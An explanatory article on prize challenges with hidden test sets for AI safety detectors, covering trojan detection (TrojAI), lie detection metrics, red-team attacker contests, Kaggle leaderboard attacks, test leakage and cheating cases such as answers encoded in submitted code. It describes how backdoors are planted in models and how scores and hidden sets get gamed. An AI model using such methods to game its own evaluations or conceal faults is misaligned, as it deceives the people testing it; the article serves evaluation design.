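# Prize challenges with hidden test sets for AI safety tools

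## How a prize challenge with a hidden test set works

In a prize challenge, an organiser sets a fixed task, opens it to many teams, and pays the teams with the best results. A research grant instead pays in advance for a plan. The teams usually write a computer program, which the organiser scores on a hidden test set, a set of examples the teams have not seen. The examples are hidden because a team that knew the answers could write a program that just repeats them, and its score would not show how well the program handles new cases.

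In AI safety, organisers have used such contests to obtain detectors, for example programs that decide whether a neural network contains a concealed fault or whether a language model is lying. Developers who report on their own detector choose the cases themselves, and may unintentionally choose ones that suit it. In a contest, the organiser chooses the cases.

*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) uses "challenge" for a time-limited contest that ranks entrants by a metric fixed in advance, "competition" for one that a panel judges, and "benchmark" for an evaluation that stays open, though usage varies. It counts 367 contests in 2023 that had either more than $1,000 in prize money or a link to a conference. The organisers of 317 of them used an outside platform. The largest platform is Google's Kaggle, with more than 16 million registered users.

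### Origins at DARPA and NIST

The format comes from speech and language research in the 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, who wanted to answer the charge that the field preferred glamorous theory to performance. DARPA used common tasks to manage its programmes. *HLT Evaluation* (Cieri, 2005) describes sponsors, researchers and evaluators agreeing on the tasks, schedule, metric and data together, with NIST, the US government's measurement institute, often serving as the evaluator. Language researchers still call such exercises shared tasks. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* describes the method as a public training set with labels, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who runs their prediction rules on hidden test data. A prize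 challenge works the same way but pays only after the results are measured, whereas DARPA and its successors paid research groups to take part.

### The task and its test cases

The organiser must first choose a task for which it knows the right answers and the entrants do not. A well-documented example is INSTINCT, which IARPA (2014), the US intelligence community's research agency, announced on 20 February 2014 as its first challenge contest. In IARPA's earlier experiments, volunteers had made promises to one another with something at stake, while instruments recorded their neural, physiological and behavioural signals. Entrants had to predict, from one volunteer's signals, whether that volunteer's partner would keep a promise. IARPA knew the answers because each partner had already kept or broken the promise.

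The answers are harder to obtain for AI safety tools. This is true of detecting backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained classifier identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misidentifies any with a yellow square. Nobody has a collection of models from real attacks and reliable records of which ones contain trojans, so organisers have to make their own. For TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoor detection, the test team trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and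 colleagues, 2026).

A model deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that others can test fault-finding tools on it, is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice of biology. Another example would be a language model trained to lie about one subject. The organiser knows the answer because they planted the fault. Models in the "clean" half of the collection can still cause false alarms, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category may have a trojan or may simply have been trained poorly. Reese and colleagues report that these false alarms were a major difficulty throughout their programme.

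The task must also specify what a tool may access. With black-box access, a tool can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activations (the values the network computes on the way to an answer). A black-box detector testing the traffic-sign classifier would have to find something like a yellow square by trial and error. A white-box detector can search the weights for statistical oddities or use them to work backwards to a likely trigger. The choice affects who can use the winning tool, because customers who use a model only through a company's online service do not have its weights.

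Some contests also have entrants make the test cases. Red teams build hard cases, and blue teams build the tools that must handle them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built coding assistants meant to be safe. The attackers conversed with the assistants in head-to-head tournaments.

### The metric

*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises organisers to express the main question as a single objective number. If a contest blends several aims into one score, entrants may improve whichever aim is easiest and neglect the others.

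AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each lie with each honest answer makes nine pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.6 each outscore all three honest answers, and the lie at 0.4 outscores the two at 0.3 and 0.2. The detector therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.89.

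Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly at a fixed threshold. If the same detector labels every answer scoring above 0.55 a lie, it catches two of the three lies and flags no honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.8, it catches only one lie, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.67. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A contest that awards prizes by AUROC therefore rewards good ranking without testing whether entrants can pick a threshold that works on new data. Balanced accuracy tests this by requiring them to commit to a threshold.

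A detector can't score well on either number by always guessing the more common class, as it can on plain accuracy. INSTINCT's organisers faced this problem because most promises in their data were kept. If 90 promises in 100 were kept, a program that always answered "trustworthy" would have an accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The US government's case study, *INSTINCT challenge*, explains that the organisers chose a related measure, d′ (d-prime), which is the distance in standard deviations between a program's signals for trustworthy and for untrustworthy cases. A prize required a d′ of at least 0.7. If both sets of signals follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 and a balanced accuracy of at most 0.64, so the threshold was modest in absolute terms.

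### Baseline and test size

A baseline is the score of an existing method, against which other scores can be compared. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which prepared INSTINCT's data, computed one using off-the-shelf techniques and used it to set the prize threshold. Escalante and colleagues want organisers to try several baseline methods, from crude to state of the art, before opening a contest. If the crude method does nearly as well as the best one, the task will not separate good entries from poor ones. If every method scores close to guessing, the task may be too hard.

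The better the winning entry is, the more test cases an organiser needs to measure its error rate. The same paper's rule of thumb for classification is to use at least N = 100/E cases, where E is the error rate of the best entry. An expected error rate of 10 per cent requires 1,000 cases, and 1 per cent requires 10,000. This keeps the statistical uncertainty at about a tenth of the error rate, so a 10 per cent error rate is uncertain by about 1 percentage point either way. Test sets of this size are practical for photographs, but each test case for a backdoor detector is a whole trained network. One TrojAI round on large language models had only twelve networks in its test set, so a single wrong classification changed the error rate by more than eight percentage points.

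Randomness within the entries adds to the noise. Some INSTINCT programs gave different predictions on every run, so the laboratory ran each of those 200 times and took the median. A contest whose proposal Escalante and colleagues reprint as a model used a harsher rule, scoring each entry on the worst of three runs.

### The training-data rule

The training-data rule limits which data entrants may use to train their systems. The strictest version allows only data that the organiser supplies, so differences in score come from method rather than from access to better data. The example proposal in *Challenge design roadmap* had a separate league with this rule, which banned pre-trained models, and a free-style league that allowed them.

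A looser version allows any public data. Entrants can then build on published datasets and models, but companies cannot gain an advantage from private archives. The organiser has to define "public" carefully and set a deadline for entrants to declare their sources.

Other contests don't restrict training, but require the program to run during scoring with no network connection and without calling any outside model. This stops an entry from looking up answers, sending the hidden cases to its developers, or passing the work to a commercial AI service or a person. It is also the only version an organiser can enforce automatically, by disconnecting the network. To check that a winner trained on permitted data, the organiser must retrain the program from the winner's code or take the winner's word. Large pre-trained models make this check even harder. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle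 found in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. An entrant who starts from such a model may break a data rule without knowing it.

### The leaderboard set and the final set

Contests usually run for weeks, and entrants want to know how they stand, so the organiser uses two separate sets of hidden data. The organiser scores entries on the leaderboard set during the contest and shows entrants the results, then scores entries once on the final set at the end to decide the prizes.

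In INSTINCT, for example, the laboratory gave entrants 40 per cent of the data, with answers, for training. Another 25 per cent was the leaderboard set. Entrants downloaded it without the answers, could upload predictions at most once a day, and saw the ten best scores on a public board. The organisers withheld the remaining 35 per cent until the contest closed. They made this portion larger than the leaderboard set to reduce the chance that a weak program would win by luck.

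The contest ran for 70 days and drew 39 solvers. According to the case study, eight algorithms passed the threshold on the leaderboard set, but only one kept up its performance on the final set. (IARPA's announcement, in Boston University's *GPN Student-Scott Kuzdeba, Wins IARPA Award!*, gives seven.) The successful algorithm, by Troy Lau and Scott Kuzdeba of the defence company BAE Systems, beat the baseline by about 15 per cent and relied heavily on heart rate and reaction time.

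The case study attributes the other failures to overfitting to the leaderboard set. Part of the drop would have happened anyway, because some programs pass a threshold by luck on that particular data. If the organiser had paid out on leaderboard scores, it would have paid for up to three algorithms, at least two of which did not work on new cases. Escalante and colleagues write that leaderboard overfitting seems largely to have disappeared since contests adopted separate phases. The INSTINCT results suggest the narrower claim that entrants still overfitted, but the final set kept the organiser from paying them for it.

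### The form of submission

Organisers can hide a test in two ways. The weaker way is to withhold the labels, so entrants receive the test items without the correct answers and send back predictions. Organisers can also sequester the test set, keeping all of it to themselves during the contest. Entrants then submit code, which the organiser runs on the hidden data. INSTINCT used withheld labels for its leaderboard and code submission for its final set.

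Entrants who have the test items can learn a lot from them even without the answers. They can see which kinds of case occur and in what proportions, label the items by hand, search the internet for the originals, or adjust a program to the items' peculiarities. *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that Kaggle's traditional contests release all the test items and hide only the answers and which items count towards the public leaderboard or the final result. In Kaggle's newer code contests, entrants see a few sample items, which Kaggle replaces with the real ones when the program runs.

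An entrant who submits code gets back a score, the running time, and any error messages or logs. Reese and colleagues chose code submission for TrojAI because they wanted an automatic detector, and a take-home test would have let researchers solve cases by hand. Code submission makes more work for both entrants and organisers. Research code tends to need its author there to run it, so TrojAI's entrants had to package everything into a self-contained file. The organisers ran a second server with a small sample of public data, where entrants could find out why a program crashed.

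Escalante and colleagues arrange the options in a hierarchy. With each step, entrants see less and their programs must do more on their own.

| What entrants send | What they have beforehand | What the organiser's machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Everything except the test answers | Compare predictions with answers |
| A trained program | Labelled training data | Run the program on the hidden test |
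| A program that can learn | Example tasks of a similar kind | Train the program on new tasks, then test it |
| A program that can learn how to learn | A starting kit and sample data | Carry out all the training and testing |

The lower rows require more computing from the organiser. The organiser often can't train entries built on large models on its own machines, and the trained program in the second row is then as far down the table as the challenge can practically go.

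### Conditions for payment

A team can rank highly and still not win a prize. INSTINCT offered $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000, but a winner had to beat the threshold on the final set and deliver source code with documentation. Only one team did, so IARPA paid out $25,000 of a possible $50,000. According to InnoCentive's *INSTINCT*, the contest page on the host platform, only US citizens, permanent residents and companies could receive the money, and winners granted the government certain rights in the solution but kept the commercial rights. DARPA also set minimum performance requirements in its Triage Challenge, on assessing casualties. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* lists a baseline to beat and thresholds for sensitivity, specificity and lead time. If an organiser sets no minimum, the best entry wins even when all the entries are poor.

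Escalante and colleagues cite an analysis that found the prize was the strongest single influence on participation in Kaggle contests, but they warn that large sums also attract people who will exploit a loophole without reporting it.

### Gaming, leakage and adaptive overfitting

Gaming a metric means raising the score without serving the metric's purpose. For example, an INSTINCT entrant could have gamed plain accuracy by answering "trustworthy" every time.

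Leakage occurs when an entry gets information about the test answers other than by solving the task. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on finding extraterrestrial signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could tell a file's class from its timestamp.

Adaptive overfitting is tuning entries to earlier scores on a hidden test set until the scores no longer reflect performance on new data. For example, a team might submit sixty slight variants of one program and keep the one that happened to score highest. Organisers cap submissions for this reason, though *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) notes that entrants can get round a cap by registering several times or coordinating with other teams. How much repeated scores reveal about the hidden set is a mathematical question, and much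 of the evidence comes from Kaggle contests and the Netflix Prize.

The three problems need different remedies. A fresh final set exposes adaptive overfitting, because a variant that scored well by chance on the earlier set has no such advantage on the new one. It does little against leakage from the way the organiser built the data, since the same process built the final set and left the same traces in it. Artificial test cases are especially prone to this. The telescope contest had a second leak of this type. The organisers had added synthetic signals to real recordings and carefully matched the averages, but the code for the synthetic part used lower numerical precision, and the tiny difference was enough to tell the classes apart. Backdoored networks and model organisms are entirely artificial, so a detector that scores well on them may have found either the fault or some trace of how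 the organiser inserted it.

### Hidden tests and real problems

Keeping a test set secret protects it from the entrants but does not make it resemble the problem the organiser cares about. InnoCentive described INSTINCT's final test set as "similar to the training data". It came from the same experiments, with volunteers who played the same kinds of game. Lau and Kuzdeba's result is therefore good evidence that their program works on more data of that kind. But IARPA wanted to know whom an intelligence officer can trust, and the 35 per cent of the data held in reserve was no more relevant to that question than the 40 per cent that everyone could see.

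The statistical reason, according to Sculley and colleagues, is that a score on held-back data estimates future performance only when future cases come from the same source as the training cases, and in practice they often do not. Some organisers have built this difference into the test. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) describes a speech-recognition programme in which researchers developed their methods on known languages and were tested each year on a surprise language. The Konwinski Prize, for programs that repair software, freezes entries for three months and then tests them on faults reported in the meantime.

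A contest on repairing software can use real faults, because users report new ones every day and each repair can be checked. Backdoors planted by real attackers and lies that a model tells for its own reasons don't turn up this way, so the organiser of a contest on either has to invent the test cases. If the invented cases are easier than real ones, or just different, the winning score will overstate how well the tool works on real cases, even if every entrant obeys the rules and the test set stays hidden.

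## Kaggle and the Netflix Prize: how scores reveal a hidden test set

Between October 2006 and July 2009, Netflix ran a contest to predict how its customers would rate films. It offered $1 million for a program at least 10 per cent more accurate than its own, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million past ratings for training, and 2.8 million cases that listed a customer, a film and a date but no rating. They uploaded predictions for all 2.8 million. Netflix used one half, the quiz set, as a leaderboard set and showed each team its score on it. It used the other half, the test set, as a final set to decide the winner. Only the judges knew which cases were in which half.

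Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared prediction error, so lower scores were better. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set, and the winner had to reach 0.8572 on the test set. When the contest closed, The Ensemble led on the quiz set with 0.8553, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had 0.8554. The two teams tied at 0.8567 on the test set, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The Ensemble would have won the million dollars if Netflix had awarded the prize based on the visible quiz scores.

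The winning program did 0.0013 worse on the test set than on the quiz set. Most of that gap probably arose because the test set was slightly harder, since Cinematch, which used only the training data, also did 0.0011 worse on it. That leaves about 0.0002 for overfitting, after 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. In theory, visible scores can cause far more overfitting than that.

### Why a visible score leaks

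Every score reveals something about the hidden answers, because the organiser calculates it from them. Suppose a leaderboard shows the exact share of correct answers on 4,000 yes-or-no rows. An entrant submits any list of answers, then changes the first answer and submits again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. By repeating this for every row, the entrant can recover the whole answer key in 4,001 submissions without building a model.

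Some metrics reveal the hidden answers faster than others. Many contests use log loss, in which entrants submit probabilities and the penalty for each row is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. An entrant could submit 73, 88 and 98 per cent on three rows and 50 per cent on all the others. Compared with a "yes", a "no" adds about 1 unit of penalty on the first of the three rows, 2 on the second and 4 on the third. The eight possible combinations of answers give eight different totals, so the entrant can work out all three answers from one score.

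### The random-guess attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that misleads a leaderboard with far fewer than 4,001 submissions. In the paper's experiment, entrants submitted yes-or-no answers for 12,000 rows. The visible score depended on 4,000 of those rows, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones.

In a slightly stronger version of the attack, the attacker submits 400 lists of coin flips. Each list gets about 2,000 of the 4,000 leaderboard rows right, with a standard deviation of √4,000/2, or about 32 rows. If a list scores below half, the attacker reverses every answer in it, which turns, for example, 1,970 correct answers into 2,030. The average distance from the middle of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 25 rows here, so after the reversals the lists average 2,025 correct answers, or 50.63 per cent.

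The attacker then takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each row. On a leaderboard row, the expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.5063, or 202.5, with a standard deviation of √400/2, or 10. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are correct. The expected number is a quarter of a standard deviation above that threshold, so, using a bell curve, the combined entry's visible score should be about 60 per cent. On the other 8,000 rows, accuracy stays at 50 per cent because the scores contained no information about which lists to reverse for those rows.

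Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 200 lists, and the same calculation gives 57 per cent.

Four hundred entries fixed in advance would have done much less harm. For a single fixed entry, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the visible score misses the true accuracy by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²n), where n is the number of rows. With k entries, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times that limit. If an organiser with 4,000 rows accepts a 5 per cent risk, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for one entry and only 3.5 points for 400, because the margin depends on the logarithm of k.

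The calculation assumes that nobody used the hidden rows to choose the entries. The attacker broke this assumption by building the final entry from 400 scores on those rows, and its visible score is wrong by 10 points. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error is of the order of √(log k / n) for k entries chosen independently of the n test rows, but can reach the order of √(k/n) when entrants adapt their entries to earlier scores. For the attack with reversals, the gain is roughly √(k/n)/π as long as k is much smaller than n.

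| Submissions, on 4,000 leaderboard rows | Best visible score among fixed random lists | Visible score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% | 50% |

### Limits and rounding

The attacker's gain grows with the number of submissions, so the simplest defence is to limit them. Netflix soon set the limit at one a day. In a yes-or-no contest whose leaderboard used as many rows as Netflix's quiz set, an attacker who submitted a random list of answers every day for three years would raise the visible score by only about 0.9 percentage points.

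Most contests have far fewer rows. Kaggle's Heritage Health Prize ran for two years with a prize pool of $3 million, and one team made 671 submissions. In a simulation of the attack on that contest, about 700 submissions moved an entry from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard without using the medical data. The simulation relied on a guess about what the hidden answers looked like, so the exact places are unreliable.

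Organisers can also publish coarser scores. Kaggle rounded to about five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 rows. Even if scores were rounded to whole percentage points, the attacker could drop every list that showed exactly 50 per cent, about half of them, and vote with the rest. The visible score would then reach about 61 per cent, slightly more than in the version above, because the dropped lists had added mostly noise. Rounding coarse enough to stop the attack would also hide the differences between honest entries.

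### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose an alternative called the Ladder. The organiser scores each entry privately and compares it with the team's best published score. If the entry is better by more than a margin chosen in advance, say 1 percentage point, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old best again. A team whose best is 70 per cent would still see 70 if its next entry scored 62, 69.5 or 70.4, but would see 71 if it scored 71.3.

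This limits how much information an attacker can gain. With a margin of 1 point, a team's score can improve at most 100 times, however many entries it sends, and all the other replies are repeats. This limits the number of possible sequences of replies, and therefore the number of different entries the attacker could construct from them. Hoeffding's inequality can then cover all of these entries at once, as if the attacker had fixed them in advance. The resulting error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound shrinks more slowly with n than the bound for fixed entries, but it again depends on k only through a logarithm.

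The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every entry. Blum and Hardt chose this goal because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen entries. The guarantee also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of rows needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with ten accounts could force the organiser to find ten times as much data.

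*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the rule, which makes the error fall as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many rows instead of eight.

Because the margin is awkward to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best row by row and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. Under the random-guess attack, its visible score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. They also re-ran a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences between the neighbouring entries were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little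 overfitting, while the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

### The reusable holdout and the final set

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed a broader problem, in which an analyst wants to ask many different questions of one hidden set. Their reusable holdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), calculates each answer on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two answers roughly agree, the analyst gets the training answer, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they disagree, the analyst gets the hidden answer with random noise added, and the disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget. Noise in the threshold for agreement limits how much the analyst can learn from which answer comes back. Once the budget runs out, the organiser needs new hidden data.

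In one experiment with the reusable holdout, an analyst used the hidden set to check which variables were related to the outcome, built a classifier from those variables and tested it on the same set. The analyst overfitted with an ordinary hidden set, but the reusable holdout prevented this. To use the method in a contest, an organiser would have to run each entry on both the training and the hidden data, so entrants would have to submit their code.

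A final set scored only once avoids the problem without these methods. Entrants get no feedback from it, so they can't tune their entries to it, and the bound for fixed entries applies. The organiser must keep it separate from the leaderboard set. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging entrants only on examples for which the leaderboard never reported a score. The final scores must also stay private until the end. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, Kaggle users once found that the site's API was returning private leaderboard results.

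### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle scores every submission on both sets and releases both scores afterwards, so its archive shows how much entrants overfitted. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covered 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared each submission's public score, on the leaderboard set, with its private score, on the final set. If entrants had overfitted badly, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

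They found little sign of this. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, private scores generally rose with public ones, and most of the average differences between the two were within 2 percentage points, about equally often in either direction. Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so they also examined the top tenth. This group's public scores were about 1 point higher than its private scores in a large contest on predicting insurance purchases, and lower by a similar amount in one on speech recognition.

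In a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap would arise if chance alone divided a submission's mistakes between the two sets. In most of the four largest contests, more submissions exceeded this gap than chance would explain, especially in the top tenth. But these contests had about 160,000 to 1.8 million test rows, and at that size a gap can be statistically significant and still far too small to matter.

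Roelofs and colleagues set aside five accuracy contests with large average gaps as outliers. In one, the organisers had not split the rows at random. In another, the data had about 4,000 rows from only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 rows. Based on the whole collection, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

That is good evidence about large contests but much weaker evidence about contests for safety tools. Roelofs and colleagues say that a small test set makes adaptive overfitting easier. A test set of whole neural networks is nearly always small. The gain from random guessing depends on the ratio of submissions to rows, so 10 submissions on a leaderboard of 100 networks would give roughly the same gain as 400 on a leaderboard of 4,000.

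### Why the attacks were rare

The random-guess attack doesn't win prizes, because Kaggle awards them on the final set, where a vote among random guesses scores 50 per cent. Even on the leaderboard, a score of 60 per cent ranks below honest entries if they reach 90.

Honest entrants also use their scores less aggressively than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt point out that people who check only whether their latest entry is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. They ignore the other scores and so learn little from them.

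Entries also resemble one another. If two programs give the same answer on 98 per cent of the rows, their scores can differ only because of the other 2 per cent, so testing both carries little more risk of a lucky result than testing one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives error bounds for similar models that are much tighter than the general bounds. Tasks with many possible answers are also harder to overfit than yes-or-no tasks, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025).

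These explanations depend on how people behave, so they may not apply to automated searches. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examines programs that try many settings of a learning algorithm and keep the one with the best validation score. In about 40 per cent of runs, the search chose a setting that did worse on new data than one it had already found, though how much worse varied. More careful validation than a single held-out set reduced the problem substantially.

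### Answers from outside the contest

None of these defences helps if entrants can find the answers elsewhere. Kaggle ran the Social Network Challenge for nine weeks from November 2010. The 119 teams had to predict links between users of an unnamed website. The organisers had copied 7.2 million links between 1.1 million users and replaced the users' names with random numbers. The test consisted of 8,960 further links, half real and half invented.

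During the contest, someone revealed on its forum that the site was Flickr, a photo-sharing service. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they then won. They downloaded their own copy of Flickr's network and looked for the same people in the contest's copy. They started with the most popular users, because someone with an unusually large following in one copy was likely to have one in the other. They identified ten of these users by eye, comparing how far their followers overlapped. Starting from those ten, a program then matched a numbered user to a Flickr user whenever the two had enough identified neighbours in common.

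The first stage matched about 120,000 users, and 99.3 per cent of the matches the team could later check were correct. By the end of the second stage, the team could look up 64.7 per cent of the test links directly. It trained an ordinary prediction program on some of the recovered answers and used it to predict the rest. The combined entry reached an AUROC of 0.981, against 0.969 for the runner-up, which used prediction alone.

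The winners' prediction program scored only 0.881 on the links they couldn't look up. Those links were harder than average, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.969, but the runner-up may well have had the better method for the task the organisers cared about. Once they had a clear lead, Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the method as novel. The final ranking also used the whole test set, including the fifth of it used for the leaderboard, but a separate final set would have made no difference because its answers would also have been on Flickr.

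Narayanan and colleagues doubt that rules or code checks can reliably prevent this. A ban on outside data deters only honest entrants. Requiring source code, as Netflix did of its winners, would expose a program that looked up the answers. But a team could train a large, complicated model on recovered test answers and submit only the model, which a reviewer would struggle to distinguish from one trained normally.

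PetFinder.my, a pet adoption site, ran a $10,000 contest on Kaggle to predict how its animals would fare. A team called BestPetting collected the real outcomes from the site and, according to DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy*, encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row. Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the team's program decoded them through layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict". The program used the real answer for only one pet in ten, so that the score would not look suspiciously good.

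The entry won, but Benjamin Minixhofer, a contestant who worked with PetFinder.my after the contest, uncovered the trick and calculated that the program would have placed about 100th without it. Kaggle disqualified the team. Disconnecting the network during scoring would not have stopped this program, because it already contained the answers.

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, which Google researchers and others proposed in 2018, shows how the same weakness could affect a safety contest. Defenders had to submit a program that could tell pictures of birds from bicycles, and the program could decline to answer. Attackers tried to find any picture that was obvious to people but that the program confidently got wrong. The programs also had to do well on ordinary photographs, so that defenders couldn't just decline everything.

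If a defender could obtain those photographs, for example from a public collection, the program could store them, answer when shown one of them, and decline every other picture. It would pass the test on ordinary photographs, and attackers could never make it give a confident wrong answer, even though it could not recognise a bird.

### Models trained on the web

Narayanan's team and BestPetting had to look for the answers. Sculley and colleagues argue that leakage is likely even when nobody intends it if models are trained on the web, because the training data may already include the test questions. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They also want tests to consist of tasks unlike anything in the model's training data, which is stricter than the traditional standard of using new examples from the same source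 as that data.

They consider contests the best way to meet this requirement. All the teams face a new task at the same time, before it can spread, and the platform can run their programs offline. Some contests even use answers that do not exist until entries close. In CAFA 5, for example, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had determined this. The organisers waited several months, then scored the predictions against newly published results. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international group of mathematicians wrote new problems.

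There is a strong case for using test questions whose answers nobody yet knows, because no training set can contain those answers. But the protection comes from the timing, which can be arranged without a contest. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, gets a similar benefit by adding questions every week from recent articles and keeping the newest ones private. Sculley and colleagues fairly object that recent public material may already have leaked, but a benchmark could also commission unpublished questions.

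Sculley and colleagues' own examples show that contests often leak. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. In another, on predicting how long AI programs take to run, the organisers had shuffled two subsets with the same random seed, and teams used the order of one to improve their predictions on the other. Sculley and colleagues reply that with thousands of teams looking, someone finds such leaks quickly and the organisers can fix them. This depends on the finder reporting the leak, and BestPetting kept quiet and took first place. Sculley and colleagues, who work or have worked at Kaggle, also don't compare how often contests and benchmarks leak, so their claim that contests do better rests on selected cases.

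Running entries offline also excludes many of the strongest models, which companies offer only over the internet, so the contest can't measure what those models can do. Admitting them would mean sending the hidden tasks to the companies' servers, which counts as a leak under Sculley and colleagues' rule. Using new tasks for every contest makes it hard to compare scores from one year to the next. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and would rather have a result they can trust than one that others can reproduce.

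Organisers of contests on detecting backdoors or lies have to make their own test cases. They can get similar protection by training new faulty models after entries close. To test whether a detector works on unfamiliar faults, they would also have to change how they insert the faults.

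## The Deepfake Detection Challenge: training-data rules and unseen fakes

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. In September 2019 Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced a contest to detect them. Kaggle hosted it from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), entrants submitted 35,109 programs for a share of $1 million.

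Facebook made the videos for the challenge. Most earlier collections showed only a few dozen people, many of them public figures who had not agreed to take part. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook paid 3,426 actors who consented to having their faces altered, and used 960 of them. The most common face-swapping method needed a separate network for each pair of faces, and each network took about a day of computing, so the team paired people who looked alike and trained 6,683 networks. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fakes.

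The leaderboard set had 4,000 clips, half of them fake, showing 214 people who were not in the training set. It also included a face-swapping method that the training set lacked. The final set had 10,000 clips, again half fake. About half the clips came from the same filming sessions but showed 260 new people, and the rest were genuine videos and deepfakes from the internet. Facebook blurred, compressed or otherwise altered most of the actor clips in both hidden sets, and in the final set it added changes that entrants had not seen, such as a flower-crown filter. Entrants submitted code and never received either set.

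The organisers ranked programs by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. Lower scores are better, and a program that gives every video a 50 per cent chance of being fake scores 0.693. Dolhansky and colleagues counted 2,114 teams, and about 40 per cent of the final submissions scored worse than 0.693.

### Why the scores fell

The best program on the leaderboard set was 82.56 per cent accurate. The winning program, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18 per cent accurate on the final set, according to Meta. Seferbekov had been fourth on the leaderboard, so the two figures are for different programs. Even so, Facebook's chief technology officer told reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy", according to VentureBeat.

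The fall could have come from overfitting to the leaderboard or from the change in the kind of video. The actor clips in the final set help separate these two causes, because they were new but came from the same production as the leaderboard clips.

| Prize-winning team | Leaderboard rank | Log loss on new actor videos | Log loss on internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
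| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
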